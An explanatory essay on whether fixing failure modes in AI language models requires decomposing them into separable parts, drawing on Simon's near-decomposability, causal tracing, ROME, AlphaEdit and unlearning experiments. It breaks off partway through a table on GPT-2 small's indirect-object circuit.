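# Does isolating a failure in an AI model require isolating its parts?

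## What the claim says and the argument for it

An AI model of the kind behind today's chat assistants is a very large mathematical function. Developers choose its general layout instead of writing its rules by hand, and a training procedure then adjusts billions of numbers until the model's outputs come close to the right ones on a great many examples. The finished model mostly works, but its errors often recur. It may always give the wrong birthplace for a particular person, or recite a stranger's phone number whenever a prompt resembles a certain web page. A recurring fault like this is called a failure mode. Engineers would like to find and remove whatever causes it inside the model without damaging anything the model does well.

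On one widespread view, they can do so only if the model comes apart into pieces with distinct jobs. The view is at home in mechanistic interpretability, the research field that tries to explain trained networks by finding the internal parts and interactions behind their behaviour. Neel Somani, in the post *The endgame for mechanistic interpretability*, puts it about as plainly as anyone. Debugging a language model, in his scheme, starts by tracing a failure to a mechanism, goes on to change that mechanism, and finishes with a proof that the change has preserved the wanted behaviour on some bounded set of inputs. His comparison is with software, where a good patch closes a security hole and introduces no new bugs. The post is more a manifesto than a result, but the argument underneath is easy to extract:

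1. A failure mode has a cause inside the model: some of its internal numbers, and the activity they give rise to, produce the wrong outputs.
2. Engineers can change that cause and leave everything else as it was only if the cause lies in a part that is separable from the rest.
3. To repair a failure is to change its cause and leave everything else as it was.
4. So engineers can repair a failure only in a model that they can decompose into separable parts.

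The conclusion follows if the premises hold. Premise 1 is close to true by construction, since a model's output depends only on its input, its internal numbers and sometimes a random draw. But it doesn't imply that the cause is small or in one place. Some failures come from something missing. A model that was never trained on a fact, for example, has no faulty part where the fact should be. Premise 3 is a definition, and a slightly unfair one, because it excludes repairs that leave the cause in place and cancel its effect later, as a filter on the model's answers does. The argument depends mostly on premise 2.

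### Three meanings of "isolate"

Part of the claim's appeal comes from the word "isolate", which covers three different jobs.

An engineer may want to delimit a failure by establishing on which inputs and under which conditions it occurs. This takes testing, and none of the premises concerns it. Knowledge of a model's insides can still help. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, discuss CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. CLIP classifies an apple as a phone if the apple has a paper label reading "phone" stuck to it. Ordinary reliability tests had not revealed this. Researchers then found neurons (small computing units) in CLIP that respond both to images and to written words, which made the behaviour easy to explain and predict. But anyone could have mapped the same failure by testing CLIP on pictures of labelled fruit, without examining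 its insides. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, add that studying behaviour also helps researchers find mechanisms, because the search normally begins with a careful record of behaviour, including odd edge cases and patterns of breakdown.

Locating a failure, by contrast, means finding the components whose activity or weights produce it, where a component is any piece of the model that someone proposes as a unit. This does require dividing the model into parts, because the location is given in terms of those parts, and a different division would give a different answer. However, the parts need not be separable in the sense of premise 2. Ylikoski makes this point about brain research in *The heuristic of decomposition and localization*. A function can be spread over several regions, and a region can take part in many functions at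 once. A model component can therefore produce a failure and also be necessary for many other functions. On Ylikoski's account, localisation does presuppose that researchers can study the components separately and make sense of what each one does.

That leaves confining a repair, which means changing the failing behaviour while leaving other behaviour as it was. Premise 2 amounts to a prediction that, without separable parts, a repair will always cause collateral damage, meaning the loss of wanted behaviour. Retraining could be a counterexample. Engineers can train the whole model a little further on corrected answers, with a penalty for any change in its answers to a sample of other questions. They don't locate any part of the model to do this, and the training may slightly change every number in it. They would have to measure whether the other behaviour survives. If it does, premise 2 is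 either false or needs a very broad notion of "part".

### Where the idea comes from

Premise 2 still has a serious intellectual history, beginning with the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon. His paper *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) describes a building whose outer walls let no heat through. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and flimsy partitions divide each room into cubicles. The cubicles start at different temperatures. After a few hours, the cubicles within each room have nearly the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After some days, the temperature is uniform throughout the building.

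Simon writes the rate of heat flow between cubicles *i* and *j* as a number *r<sub>ij</sub>* and arranges these numbers in a table, with the cubicles of each room side by side. The large entries form square blocks along the diagonal, one per room, and every entry outside the blocks is smaller than some small number ε. He calls a system with such a table nearly decomposable. Its subsystems behave almost independently in the short run, and in the long run each depends on the others only in an aggregate way, so one thermometer per room is enough.

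This is encouraging for repair. A heater placed in one room barely changes the temperature of the others at first. But some heat still leaks between rooms, and ε measures how much.

Simon thought nearly decomposable systems were a tiny minority of all conceivable systems but very common in nature. He explained why with the example of two watchmakers who each build watches of 1,000 parts. Tempus's unfinished watch falls apart whenever the phone rings, while Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts and loses only the one he is working on. If there is a 1% chance of interruption each time a part is added, Tempus needs about four thousand times as long per watch. Similarly, complex systems have time to evolve if they grow out of stable intermediate forms. It is doubtful how far this argument applies to neural networks. Training adjusts all the parameters together, a little at a time, and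 nothing falls apart when it stops, so the pressure that favours Hora is missing, or at least takes some other form. Simon also allowed that complex systems without this structure could exist, and suspected that they might largely "escape our observation and our understanding".

Bechtel and Richardson (1993), in *Discovering complexity*, turned near-decomposability into an account of how biologists work. In Ylikoski's summary of their scheme, decomposition divides a system's task into sub-tasks and the system into parts, and localisation is the hypothesis that a certain part performs a certain sub-task. The crudest version, direct localisation, assigns a whole capacity to one place, as the phrenologists did with bumps on the skull. Even when it succeeds, researchers learn where something happens but not how. In complex localisation, researchers keep splitting the task until the sub-tasks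 match parts they can find. A failed attempt is useful because it shows that the split was wrong or too coarse.

Bechtel and Richardson offered this as a heuristic, a shortcut that gives systematically wrong answers when its assumptions do not hold. Silberstein and Chemero, in *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences*, argue that neuroscience already contains explanations that violate both decomposition and localisation. The claim about AI models is therefore stronger than its source. Biologists try decomposition first because it often works, but under premise 2, no one can fix a system unless it can be decomposed.

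Programmers do something similar in fault localisation, the search for the faulty piece of a program. One common technique runs the program on many tests, records which lines each test executes, and ranks the lines by how much more often they run in failing tests than in passing ones. The programmer then checks the highest-ranked lines. Another of Simon's examples, a safe with ten dials of a hundred settings each, shows why separate parts make this sort of search feasible. A blind search for the combination takes fifty billion billion tries on average. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, the average falls to five hundred. Well-organised software has a similar advantage, because a programmer can test one function while leaving the rest unchanged.

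*Why deep learning needs its own debugging tools* (2026) says that a conventional program fails at a line a programmer can point to, while a network has no such line. This makes the ranking technique hard to apply. In an ordinary dense network, nearly every internal number takes part in every calculation, so the record would show nearly every "line" running in every test. Some software engineers have therefore tried to divide networks into modules. *What if a neural network were built from parts you could reuse* (2026), a laboratory's account of its own work, reports that the laboratory first succeeded in decomposing a trained network in 2020. It also notes that changing a network's behaviour usually means retraining the whole network, so people do change networks without modules, though doing so is expensive.

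Premise 2 appears almost word for word in one philosophical definition of a mechanism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) attributes to James Woodward and others the requirement that causal relations in a mechanism be "modular", meaning that it should be physically possible to intervene on one cause without disrupting the relationships among the other variables. It also gives a more widely adopted "minimal" definition, on which a mechanism consists of parts whose activities and interactions are organised so that they are responsible for the phenomenon. That definition omits modularity to include systems that are only partly decomposable. So one can consistently hold that a failure has a mechanism and deny that anyone can change that mechanism alone.

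Kästner and Crook apply the biologists' strategy to AI and expect it to enable "surgical interventions" on models. Their main example is a study of InceptionV1, an image classifier. Chris Olah and colleagues traced how a group of neurons spanning five early layers and about 50,000 parameters detects curves, then set the weights of an artificial copy by hand. The copy responded to test images much as the original did. The study is strong evidence that researchers can find and understand a part produced by training rather than design, but weaker evidence that they can repair one, because the curve detectors were not failing. Kästner and Crook answer the objection that neural networks cannot be decomposed by saying that decomposability comes in degrees and that only trying will show how decomposable a given network is. Their reply is reasonable, but it weakens premise 2, because if separability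 comes in degrees, the damage a repair must do presumably does too.

### The pieces of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, a design that processes text as a row of tokens (words or fragments of words). The model turns each token into a list of numbers, its vector, and refines that vector through a stack of layers. The running vector at each position is the residual stream. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in, so that, apart from some rescaling, the vector at the end is a plain sum:

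final vector = starting vector + everything the attention heads added + everything the neurons added

An attention head moves information between positions. For each token, it computes how much weight to give each earlier token, then adds a transformed blend of the information at those positions to the stream. A neuron works at one position only. It computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, passes the sum through a simple non-linear function (one common choice turns negative sums into zero), and adds the result back along its own direction. The weights are the multipliers in all these calculations. Training adjusts the weights, whereas the activity of heads and neurons changes with every prompt. A last set of weights converts the final vector into a score for each possible next token.

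OpenAI released GPT-2 small in 2019, and researchers still like it for its modest size. It has 12 layers, 144 attention heads, 36,864 neurons and about 124 million weights. Its residual stream is 768 numbers wide.

The sum makes the pieces look more separable than they are. A researcher can subtract one head's contribution from the total, but later layers computed their own contributions from a stream that included it. Heads, neurons and layers may also be the wrong pieces. Designers chose them before training, and the jobs that emerge in training need not follow those divisions. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) starts from the observation that they generally do not. One proposed reason is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons, so that many concepts share each neuron. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey et al.,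 2025) therefore treats decomposition as a research problem in its own right, which comes before describing what the parts do and checking the description.

### Switching parts off and swapping their activity

Ablation is one of the two main experiments for locating a failure. The researcher switches a component off and checks how the output changes. This means replacing the component's activity with zero or, often better, with its average over many inputs, since a component that normally outputs a value near 4 sends a very unusual signal when it outputs 0. If the failure disappears, the component was contributing to it on that input. If nothing changes, the component may be irrelevant, or other components may have compensated for its absence, which is called self-repair.

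Activation patching compares two runs. Take the prompts "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is".

1. Run the model on the French prompt and store the activity of every component.
2. Run it on the Italian prompt and record the output, which should favour "Rome".
3. Run the Italian prompt again, but overwrite one component's activity with the value stored from the French run, and let everything downstream recompute.
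4. Measure how far the output has moved towards "Paris".

For the measurement, let *d* be the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome". The effect of the patch is

(*d*<sub>patched</sub> − *d*<sub>Italy</sub>) / (*d*<sub>France</sub> − *d*<sub>Italy</sub>)

which is 0 if the patch did nothing and 1 if it switched the answer completely. With *d* at 6 for the French prompt, −6 for the Italian one and 3 after the patch, the effect is 9/12, or 0.75. To study a failure, a researcher pairs a prompt that triggers it with a similar prompt that does not. A high value shows that the component carries much of what distinguishes those two runs. It leaves open what else the component does on other prompts, and a repair depends on exactly that.

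### A network with two outputs

Suppose that on one input two hidden units have the values *h*<sub>1</sub> = 3 and *h*<sub>2</sub> = 2. Output A is their sum, 5, and output B is their difference, *h*<sub>1</sub> − *h*<sub>2</sub> = 1. B is correct, but A should be 3.

| Change | A (should be 3) | B (should be 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5 | 1 |
| Delete *h*<sub>2</sub> | 3 | 3 |
| Set A's weight on *h*<sub>2</sub> to zero | 3 | 1 |

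Deleting *h*<sub>2</sub> is an ablation, and because it corrects A, the search has succeeded by that test. But it is a bad repair, because B uses the same unit. Cutting the connection from *h*<sub>2</sub> to A corrects A without affecting B. A unit can therefore be the true location of a failure but the wrong place to repair it. Finding that two behaviours share a unit does not show that engineers cannot change one of them alone, since they may only need a more precise change than deleting the unit.

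The table covers only one input, though, which is not enough to establish a general repair. If A's weights on the two units are *a* and *b*, any pair with 3*a* + 2*b* = 3 gives the right answer here. Cutting the connection (*a* = 1, *b* = 0) works, and so does *a* = 0, *b* = 1.5. On a new input with *h*<sub>1</sub> = 4 and *h*<sub>2</sub> = 1, the first gives A = 4 and the second gives A = 1.5. If the right answer there is known to be 4, only cutting the connection fits both inputs. If the right answer there is 5, plain addition was correct for the new input, and cutting the connection damages A itself. Real models have billions of weights, and engineers check a repair on a tiny fraction of possible inputs.

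### What counts as a component

Cutting the connection changed only one piece of the network and fixed the failure, which fits the claim if any set of weights counts as a component. But under that definition, the claim is true of every successful repair to a model's weights, because the component is whichever weights changed. Even retraining that changes every weight qualifies, with the whole model as the "part". The claim then gives engineers no guidance about any such repair.

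The claim becomes substantive once a component must have a function of its own. It should be possible to describe what the component does without mentioning the repair, and that description should hold on inputs other than the failing ones and predict what happens when the component changes. A's weight on *h*<sub>2</sub> does poorly by this standard, because all we can say about it is that it passes *h*<sub>2</sub> to A. Philosophers have proposed standards of varying strictness. Some require only Simon's condition, that interactions within a part be stronger than those between parts. Stuart Glennan, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, once required that a part could in principle be removed and its properties studied in another context. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* starts from the fact that a network's parameters can be split in many ways, not all of which reflect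 its mechanisms. Its criteria for a good split are that the components add up to the original network, that few of them are active on any one input, and that each is as simple as possible.

Williams and colleagues doubt that any one decomposition is the true one. They would judge a decomposition by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose. That seems right as advice to researchers, but it can make the claim trivial again. If a successful intervention is enough to validate a decomposition, then every successful repair validates the decomposition it used, and no evidence could count against the claim. Requiring prediction as well prevents this, because researchers must then say what a component does before they find out whether changing it worked.

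Four questions then apply to any reported repair: whether the researchers located the cause, and in which components; whether they fixed the failure on new inputs as well as the ones they worked with; whether the fix depended on the location; and what else the repair broke. The third question requires a comparison, because a successful edit at the identified location proves little if the same edit works as well elsewhere in the model, or if retraining without any location also fixes the failure. The answer to the fourth is only as good as the tests, since damage to an ability that nobody measures will not show up in the results.

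## Correcting a wrong fact

GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-weight model from the same family as GPT-2 small, describes the physicist Robert Millikan as an astronomer. Few failure modes are simpler, because the error concerns one person and one property, anyone can look up the right answer, and a good repair would change only what the model writes about Millikan's field. If engineers can repair any failure by finding the part responsible, they should be able to repair this one.

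The best-known method comes from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022). The paper introduced causal tracing, which searches for where a model recalls a fact, and Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which overwrites the fact there. The models studied are small and old by today's standards, but "locate, then edit" is still the usual approach.

Most experiments with this recipe make a model less accurate by inserting false statements. Meng and colleagues compiled CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 records built around false statements such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine", and tested whether an edit could make the model produce them. The model gives such statements a low probability before the edit, so a success can't be put down to chance. Engineers would insert a true statement in the same way. However, these tests overwrite something the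 model has learned, while a real error may come from something it never learned, in which case there is no old location to find.

### Causal tracing

Causal tracing is activation patching in which the second prompt is a damaged copy of the first. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) uses the example prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of".

1. Run the model normally and store the hidden state (the running vector in the residual stream) at every token and layer. The probability of "Seattle" is 0.923.
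2. Add random noise to the vectors for the tokens of "Space Needle" before the first layer, and run the model again. The probability falls to 0.001.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the clean hidden state at one token and one layer, and let everything downstream recompute.
4. Record how much of the lost probability comes back, then do the same for every other token and layer.

A state's tracing effect is the fraction of the lost probability that it restores, calculated as in the Paris and Rome example. A state that brings "Seattle" back to 0.46 has an effect of about one half.

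Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring a single state, at layer 15 on the last token of the subject's name, recovered as much as 8.7 of those points. States near the end of the prompt in the last layers also had strong effects, which was expected because the model is about to produce its answer there, but the effect in the middle layers was new.

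They then separately traced each layer's attention and its feed-forward module, which consists of all the neurons in the layer. At the last token of the name, restoring feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. They also held the feed-forward modules at their noisy values while restoring earlier states. The states in the lowest layers then lost their effect, which suggests that these states influence the answer through feed-forward modules in higher layers.

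Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward modules in the middle layers take in a subject's name and add its properties to the stream. Attention, they concluded, later copies the relevant property to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact equally well. If so, there is little point in tracing each fact separately before editing it.

### The ROME edit

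A feed-forward module contains two weight matrices. The first determines how active each neuron is, and the second, *W*, turns that activity into the vector that the module adds to the stream. ROME treats *W* as a lookup table. The key, *k*, is the neurons' activity at the end of "Pierre Curie", and the value, *Wk*, is whatever this layer adds about him. The edit has three steps.

1. Find the key by averaging the neurons' activity for "Pierre Curie" over 50 short random openings, so that it does not depend on one context.
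2. Find the new value by a numerical search for a vector that makes the model answer "medicine" when it replaces the module's output. A penalty keeps the model's continuations of "Pierre Curie is a" close to what they were.
3. Change *W* so that the key now retrieves the new value.

The last step has an exact solution:

*W*<sub>edited</sub> = *W* + Λ(*C*<sup>−1</sup>*k*<sub>new</sub>)<sup>T</sup>, with Λ = (*v*<sub>new</sub> − *Wk*<sub>new</sub>) / ((*C*<sup>−1</sup>*k*<sub>new</sub>)<sup>T</sup>*k*<sub>new</sub>)

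*C* summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text and is estimated from Wikipedia. The added matrix is "rank-one", meaning that it is a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers. It can change every weight in *W*, but it moves the module's output along only one direction.

Multiplying the edited matrix by *k*<sub>new</sub> gives exactly *v*<sub>new</sub>. For any other key *k*, the output shifts by the same vector, *v*<sub>new</sub> − *Wk*<sub>new</sub>, times the fraction

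(*k*<sub>new</sub><sup>T</sup>*C*<sup>−1</sup>*k*) / (*k*<sub>new</sub><sup>T</sup>*C*<sup>−1</sup>*k*<sub>new</sub>)

This measures how much the two keys overlap. In a toy case with two neurons, let *C* be the identity matrix, so that it drops out. If Curie's key is (1, 0) and another scientist's is (0.6, 0.8), the other scientist receives 60% of Curie's edit. A scientist whose key is (0, 1) would receive none of it. So collateral damage should fall mainly on subjects whose keys resemble the edited subject's.

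CounterFact tests whether an edit changes the model's answers about similar subjects. On 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL, each made separately, ROME made the false answer more probable than the true one every time, and in 96.4% of rephrased prompts. For similar subjects, the true answer was still more probable in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning (further training) of a single layer succeeded just as often on the edited prompts but reduced the figure for similar subjects to 40.4%. After ROME's Curie edit, GPT-2 XL wrote about Curie working with the physician Joseph Lister and still described Millikan as an astronomer. After the same edit with two rival methods, it described Millikan as a medical scientist.

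ROME confines the change quite well when editing a single fact, but the edit applies more narrowly than a person's knowledge would. For example, editing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" does not change the model's answer when the prompt names Seattle and asks for its landmark.

### Tracing strength and edit success

Meng and colleagues also tried ROME at every layer. On average across many facts, edits generalised best in the middle layers, where the average tracing effects were strong. The researchers took this as confirmation that the facts are stored there. But an engineer correcting one wrong fact needs to know whether the layer where tracing finds that particular fact is the best layer for editing it.

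Hase and colleagues tested this on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, using 652 facts that it completed correctly. They traced each fact through the feed-forward layers, restoring five layers at a time. Then they applied ROME at nine layers and measured how far each edit raised the probability of the false answer, as a share of the largest possible rise. The correlation between tracing strength and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default for this model, and close to zero at most other layers.

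| Used to predict edit success | Variance explained |
| --- | --- |
| Which layer was edited | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect at that layer | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain, and the failures at the last layer probably account for much of the 94.7%. But near-uniform success itself counts against the idea that an edit must be made in the right place. The finding also held for GPT-2 XL, for a second dataset, and for scores based on rephrased prompts and neighbouring subjects, where there was more room for differences.

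Hase and colleagues also tested whether tracing helps with other kinds of edit, including erasing facts, strengthening them and two further tasks, using four editing methods. Tracing results never explained more than 3.2 percentage points of the variance in editing success beyond what the choice of layer explained. They helped most clearly in an artificial task, in which the edit had to make the model answer correctly despite noise added to the subject of the prompt, as in causal tracing. Even there, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

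The structure of a transformer may explain why an edit can succeed at a layer where tracing did not find the fact. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so an edit only has to outweigh the old answer, not remove it. Suppose layers 16 to 20 together push the output 4 units towards "Seattle". If an edit at layer 6 ends up pushing it 10 units towards "Paris", the model will answer "Paris" even though the old contribution is still there. ROME's search for a new value also takes account of all the later layers, so it can find a vector suited to whichever layer the engineer picked. Hase and colleagues put the hypothesis this way: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They also see a difficulty with it, because swapping a transformer's layers arbitrarily does great damage, so it ought to matter where information enters the stream.

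Later results suggest that the best layer to edit depends more on the model than on the individual fact. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, edited each fact at every layer of three models with up to 12 billion weights. Using one fixed layer for a whole dataset worked nearly as well as using the best layer for each fact. In GPT-2 XL, for example, the fixed layer scored 98.7% on CounterFact, compared with 100% for the best layer for each fact. The best layers differed between models but changed little between datasets. On another set of factual questions, randomly chosen layers still gave success rates of 82% to 96% on the edited prompt, compared with 95% to 99% for layers chosen by a gradient-based method. The gap was larger on rephrased questions, where random layers scored 59% in GPT-2 XL and chosen layers scored 82%. The choice of layer therefore matters,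 particularly for how well an edit generalises, but engineers can make it once per model.

Two studies that look more favourable to tracing also use averages, so neither conflicts with what Hase and colleagues found for individual facts. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examined models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Tracing strength and edit success had a correlation of 0.98 across the layers of one such model, but 0.33 in another. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) found that, in models that take speech as input, layers with stronger average tracing effects gave better and more specific edits. Tracing a single fact may also give inconsistent results. In a few examples from *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris traced to layer 16, 12 or 20 depending on the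 wording of the prompt.

### Edits at random locations

Researchers often reason in the other direction too, treating a successful edit as evidence that they have found where a behaviour is located. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tested that inference on whether the model Alpaca-7B answers questions truthfully, which is a broader behaviour than recalling a single fact.

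The researchers first repeated an earlier experiment. For each of the model's 1,024 attention heads, they trained a probe, a simple classifier, to distinguish truthful from untruthful answers using only that head's activity. They then added a fixed vector to the output of each of the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. This made the model's answers more truthful. Doing the same to 16 random heads had a much smaller effect, and the difference was very unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 1.6 × 10<sup>−8</sup>). By the usual standards, this is good evidence that truthfulness is located in the 16 chosen heads.

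However, the added vectors came from the same activity statistics that had selected the heads, so the random heads may simply have received poor edits. Wang and Veitch therefore looked for the best possible edit at each location. They took pairs of truthful and untruthful answers to the same question and used a standard alignment method, IPO, to make the truthful answer more probable relative to the other, up to a set margin. The training could change each layer's output only in this form:

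new output = old output + (*a* · *o*) × Σ<sub>*h*</sub> *W<sub>h</sub>b<sub>h</sub>*

Here *o* is the activity of all the heads in the layer, *W<sub>h</sub>* is the matrix through which head *h* writes to the residual stream, and *a* and *b* are learned in training. The product *a* · *o* sets the strength of the edit, and the sum sets its direction. They restricted the edit to certain heads by fixing *b<sub>h</sub>* at zero for all the others. The same procedure with no restriction aligned the full model and served as the benchmark.

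Edits at the 16 probed heads worked about as well as aligning the full model, but in many cases so did edits at 16 random heads. Wang and Veitch then edited 24 random heads one at a time. Five of these edits also matched aligning the full model, though none was at a head with an accurate probe. One-head edits are somewhat less local than they sound, since only *b* is restricted and the strength of the edit can still depend on every head in its layer. The same is true of edits at the probed heads, so this doesn't strengthen the case for those heads.

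A successful edit therefore shows that someone can steer the behaviour from the edited location, but not that the behaviour is located there. To show more, a researcher has to compare that location with others, using the best available edit at each. Even that isn't enough for someone who wants to monitor a model's truthfulness by watching a few heads, because those heads must also be necessary for it. A repair requires less, since engineers can use any location where they can make the change without side effects. Wang and Veitch say little about side effects, because their main check was whether the answers stayed informative.

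Claims about where an ordinary model stores a fact are hard to settle because no one has an independent record of the location. *LACUNA* (2026) avoids this problem by choosing the storage location before the model is trained on the data.

### Aiming at the lookup stage

If an edit only outweighs the old fact, the model may still give the old fact in answer to a different question. Guo, Syed and colleagues argue in *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) that causal tracing encourages this kind of edit. The method ranks components by their effect on the output, so it tends to favour those that turn an already retrieved fact into an answer. They recommend editing the earlier stage, fact lookup, where the model retrieves the fact.

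They worked with Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, mainly on facts about 1,567 basketball, baseball and football players. To find the lookup stage, they trained probes to identify an athlete's sport from the model's activity at each layer. The probes' accuracy rose steeply between layers 2 and 7 in Gemma-7B and between layers 2 and 8 in the other two models, so they treated the feed-forward modules in those layers as the lookup stage. They then fine-tuned only the selected components, with extra training terms to protect other facts and general language ability. The lookup, causal-tracing and random selections contained equal numbers of weights.

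One experiment tested unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it loses specified knowledge and keeps the rest. The aim was to remove the models' knowledge of which athletes play basketball. The first two columns of the table show the share of basketball players whose sport the model still identified correctly, so lower is better. The last column shows accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, where higher is better.

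| Weights open to change | Original wording | Multiple choice | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lookup stage | 0.002 | 0.110 | 0.613 |
| Causal tracing | 0.201 | 0.849 | 0.611 |
| Random components | 0.952 | 0.822 | 0.612 |
| All feed-forward modules | 0.000 | 0.279 | 0.606 |
| Whole model | 0.000 | 0.196 | 0.595 |

After the edits guided by causal tracing, the models still chose basketball 85% of the time in a multiple-choice question. In a related experiment, Guo and colleagues replaced individual athletes' sports with wrong ones, then retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. The retraining brought back up to 63% of the supposedly forgotten answers after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup stage. Probes also showed that the original sport was almost intact in the early layers of the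 models whose edits were guided by causal tracing.

These results are better evidence that one way of locating facts beats another than that engineers need to locate facts at all. The multiple-choice score was 0.196 after updating the whole model and 0.110 after editing the lookup stage. Guessing among four sports would score about 0.25, so it is unclear whether the lower score means that less knowledge remained. In the retraining test, whole-model and random edits were competitive with lookup edits. Random edits may have been at a disadvantage in general, because they used training settings tuned for causal tracing. Lookup edits had their clearest advantage when the models had to learn a new sport for individual athletes, since only those edits carried over to multiple choice to any useful extent.

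Later findings are mixed on whether it helps to locate the knowledge first. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning, describes controlled experiments in which changing randomly selected regions of a model removed knowledge just as well as changing the regions identified as storing it. According to *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026), studies of knowledge editing and unlearning report that changing identified components works far better than changing random ones. The paper suggests this is because the feed-forward circuits that handle knowledge tend to stay in place during further training.

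Still, the lookup stage comes closer than anything else here to being a component with its own function. Guo and colleagues could describe what it does before editing it, and correctly predicted that edits there would be harder to undo than edits guided by causal tracing. But its function is to retrieve facts in general. For 16 facts from CounterFact, the stage they identified contained about 1.13 billion weights. The repair depends on locating a processing stage that many facts share, and training then determines which of its weights change.

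### From one edit to thousands

A model has many wrong facts, and the small side effects of correcting each one add up. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applied ROME repeatedly to the same model and found that facts about neighbouring subjects changed and earlier edits disappeared. ROME's successor MEMIT, from *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), calculates one update for a batch of facts and spreads it over several layers. It can handle about a hundred times as many edits as earlier methods. In the repeated-editing test, the model lost roughly a third as many earlier edits with MEMIT as with ROME, but neighbouring facts still deteriorated steadily.

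AlphaEdit, from Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tries to prevent the damage with linear algebra. It collects the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia into a matrix *K*<sub>0</sub> and looks for directions that these keys do not use. A projection *P* then removes every other direction from the proposed update Δ, so that

(*W* + Δ*P*)*K*<sub>0</sub> = *WK*<sub>0</sub>

and the outputs for the protected keys stay the same. In the toy case with two neurons, suppose that all the protected keys lie along (1, 0). An edit for a subject with key (0.6, 0.8) can then work only through the second neuron, and the protected facts don't change. Real keys leave few directions completely unused, so AlphaEdit also counts directions with very little use as free, and the protection is approximate.

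After 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, AlphaEdit succeeded on 98.9% of CounterFact prompts, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT and 64.4% for ROME, but accuracy on neighbouring facts fell from 89.5% to 67.9%. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, obtained nearly the same scores, then continued to 10,000 edits. By 5,000, the success rate had dropped to between 48% and 49% in all four models they followed. It later recovered in GPT-J, which they could not explain. By 10,000 edits, Llama-3-8B's MMLU score had fallen from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1, and the model had also become worse at refusing unsafe requests while answering harmless ones. The edits had little effect on Phi-3, and fewer than half succeeded in Gemma-2, possibly because those models arrange their feed-forward layers differently. Even after 2,000 edits, the edited models often produced incoherent text, though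 a software fault may be partly responsible.

AlphaEdit does separate out some directions, but they have no function until an edit uses them. The number of these directions is limited, and Suresh and Hariharan suspect that the drop around 5,000 edits comes from running out of them.

Some researchers have instead designed models to store facts separately from the start. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) describes a one-layer transformer with a feed-forward module made to store facts. The researchers edit the facts by training a new module on the altered set and replacing the old module with it. In a follow-up, *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026), this swap changed the facts almost perfectly and worsened the model's predictions of other words by at most 6%, as measured by perplexity. MEMIT and AlphaEdit also did little damage but edited less reliably when many facts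 changed, while ROME did severe damage. So a separable part makes it much easier to correct facts without harming the rest of the model, at least in a very small model with one fixed prompt for each fact. Language models trained in the ordinary way have no such module to swap.

### How far a fact can be isolated

An engineer can find how far the Millikan error extends by testing prompts about Millikan and other physicists, without looking inside the model. Engineers can also confine the repair fairly well if they make only a few edits. Researchers can locate the error only roughly. They can find the layers where a model retrieves facts about a named person, and edits there seem to generalise better, but no experiment has found a separate part that holds Millikan's profession and that a repair must target.

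Premise 2 is too strong for this case. ROME needs the keys for different subjects to overlap little, but it doesn't need a separate part for each fact. The overlap corresponds to ε, the leakage between rooms in Simon's building. One edit leaks very little, but the leakage from thousands of edits can ruin the model.

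## Components that compensate when others are switched off

Switching a component off may not reveal that it contributes to a failure, because other components can compensate for the loss, an effect called self-repair. Researchers ran into this problem while studying indirect object identification, a task that GPT-2 small does well. Given an unfinished sentence that mentions Mary and John going shopping and then ends with "John gave a drink to", the model adds "Mary", the indirect object of the sentence.

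### How GPT-2 small picks the name

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, looked for the circuit, or set of connected components, that carries out this behaviour. They measured performance as the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". Across 100,000 sentences of this kind, the difference averaged 3.56, and the model scored the right name higher 99.3% of the time.

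The researchers worked backwards from the output, using activation patching to replace the activity passing between components with activity from sentences containing three unrelated names. They identified 26 of the model's 144 attention heads that together find the names, discard the one that occurs twice and output the one that remains.

| Class of heads | Role |
| --- | --- |
| Previous-token heads | Record at each word which word came before it |
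| Duplicate-token heads | Detect that "John" has occurred before, and where |
| Induction heads | Detect the same repetition by another route, using the previous-token heads |
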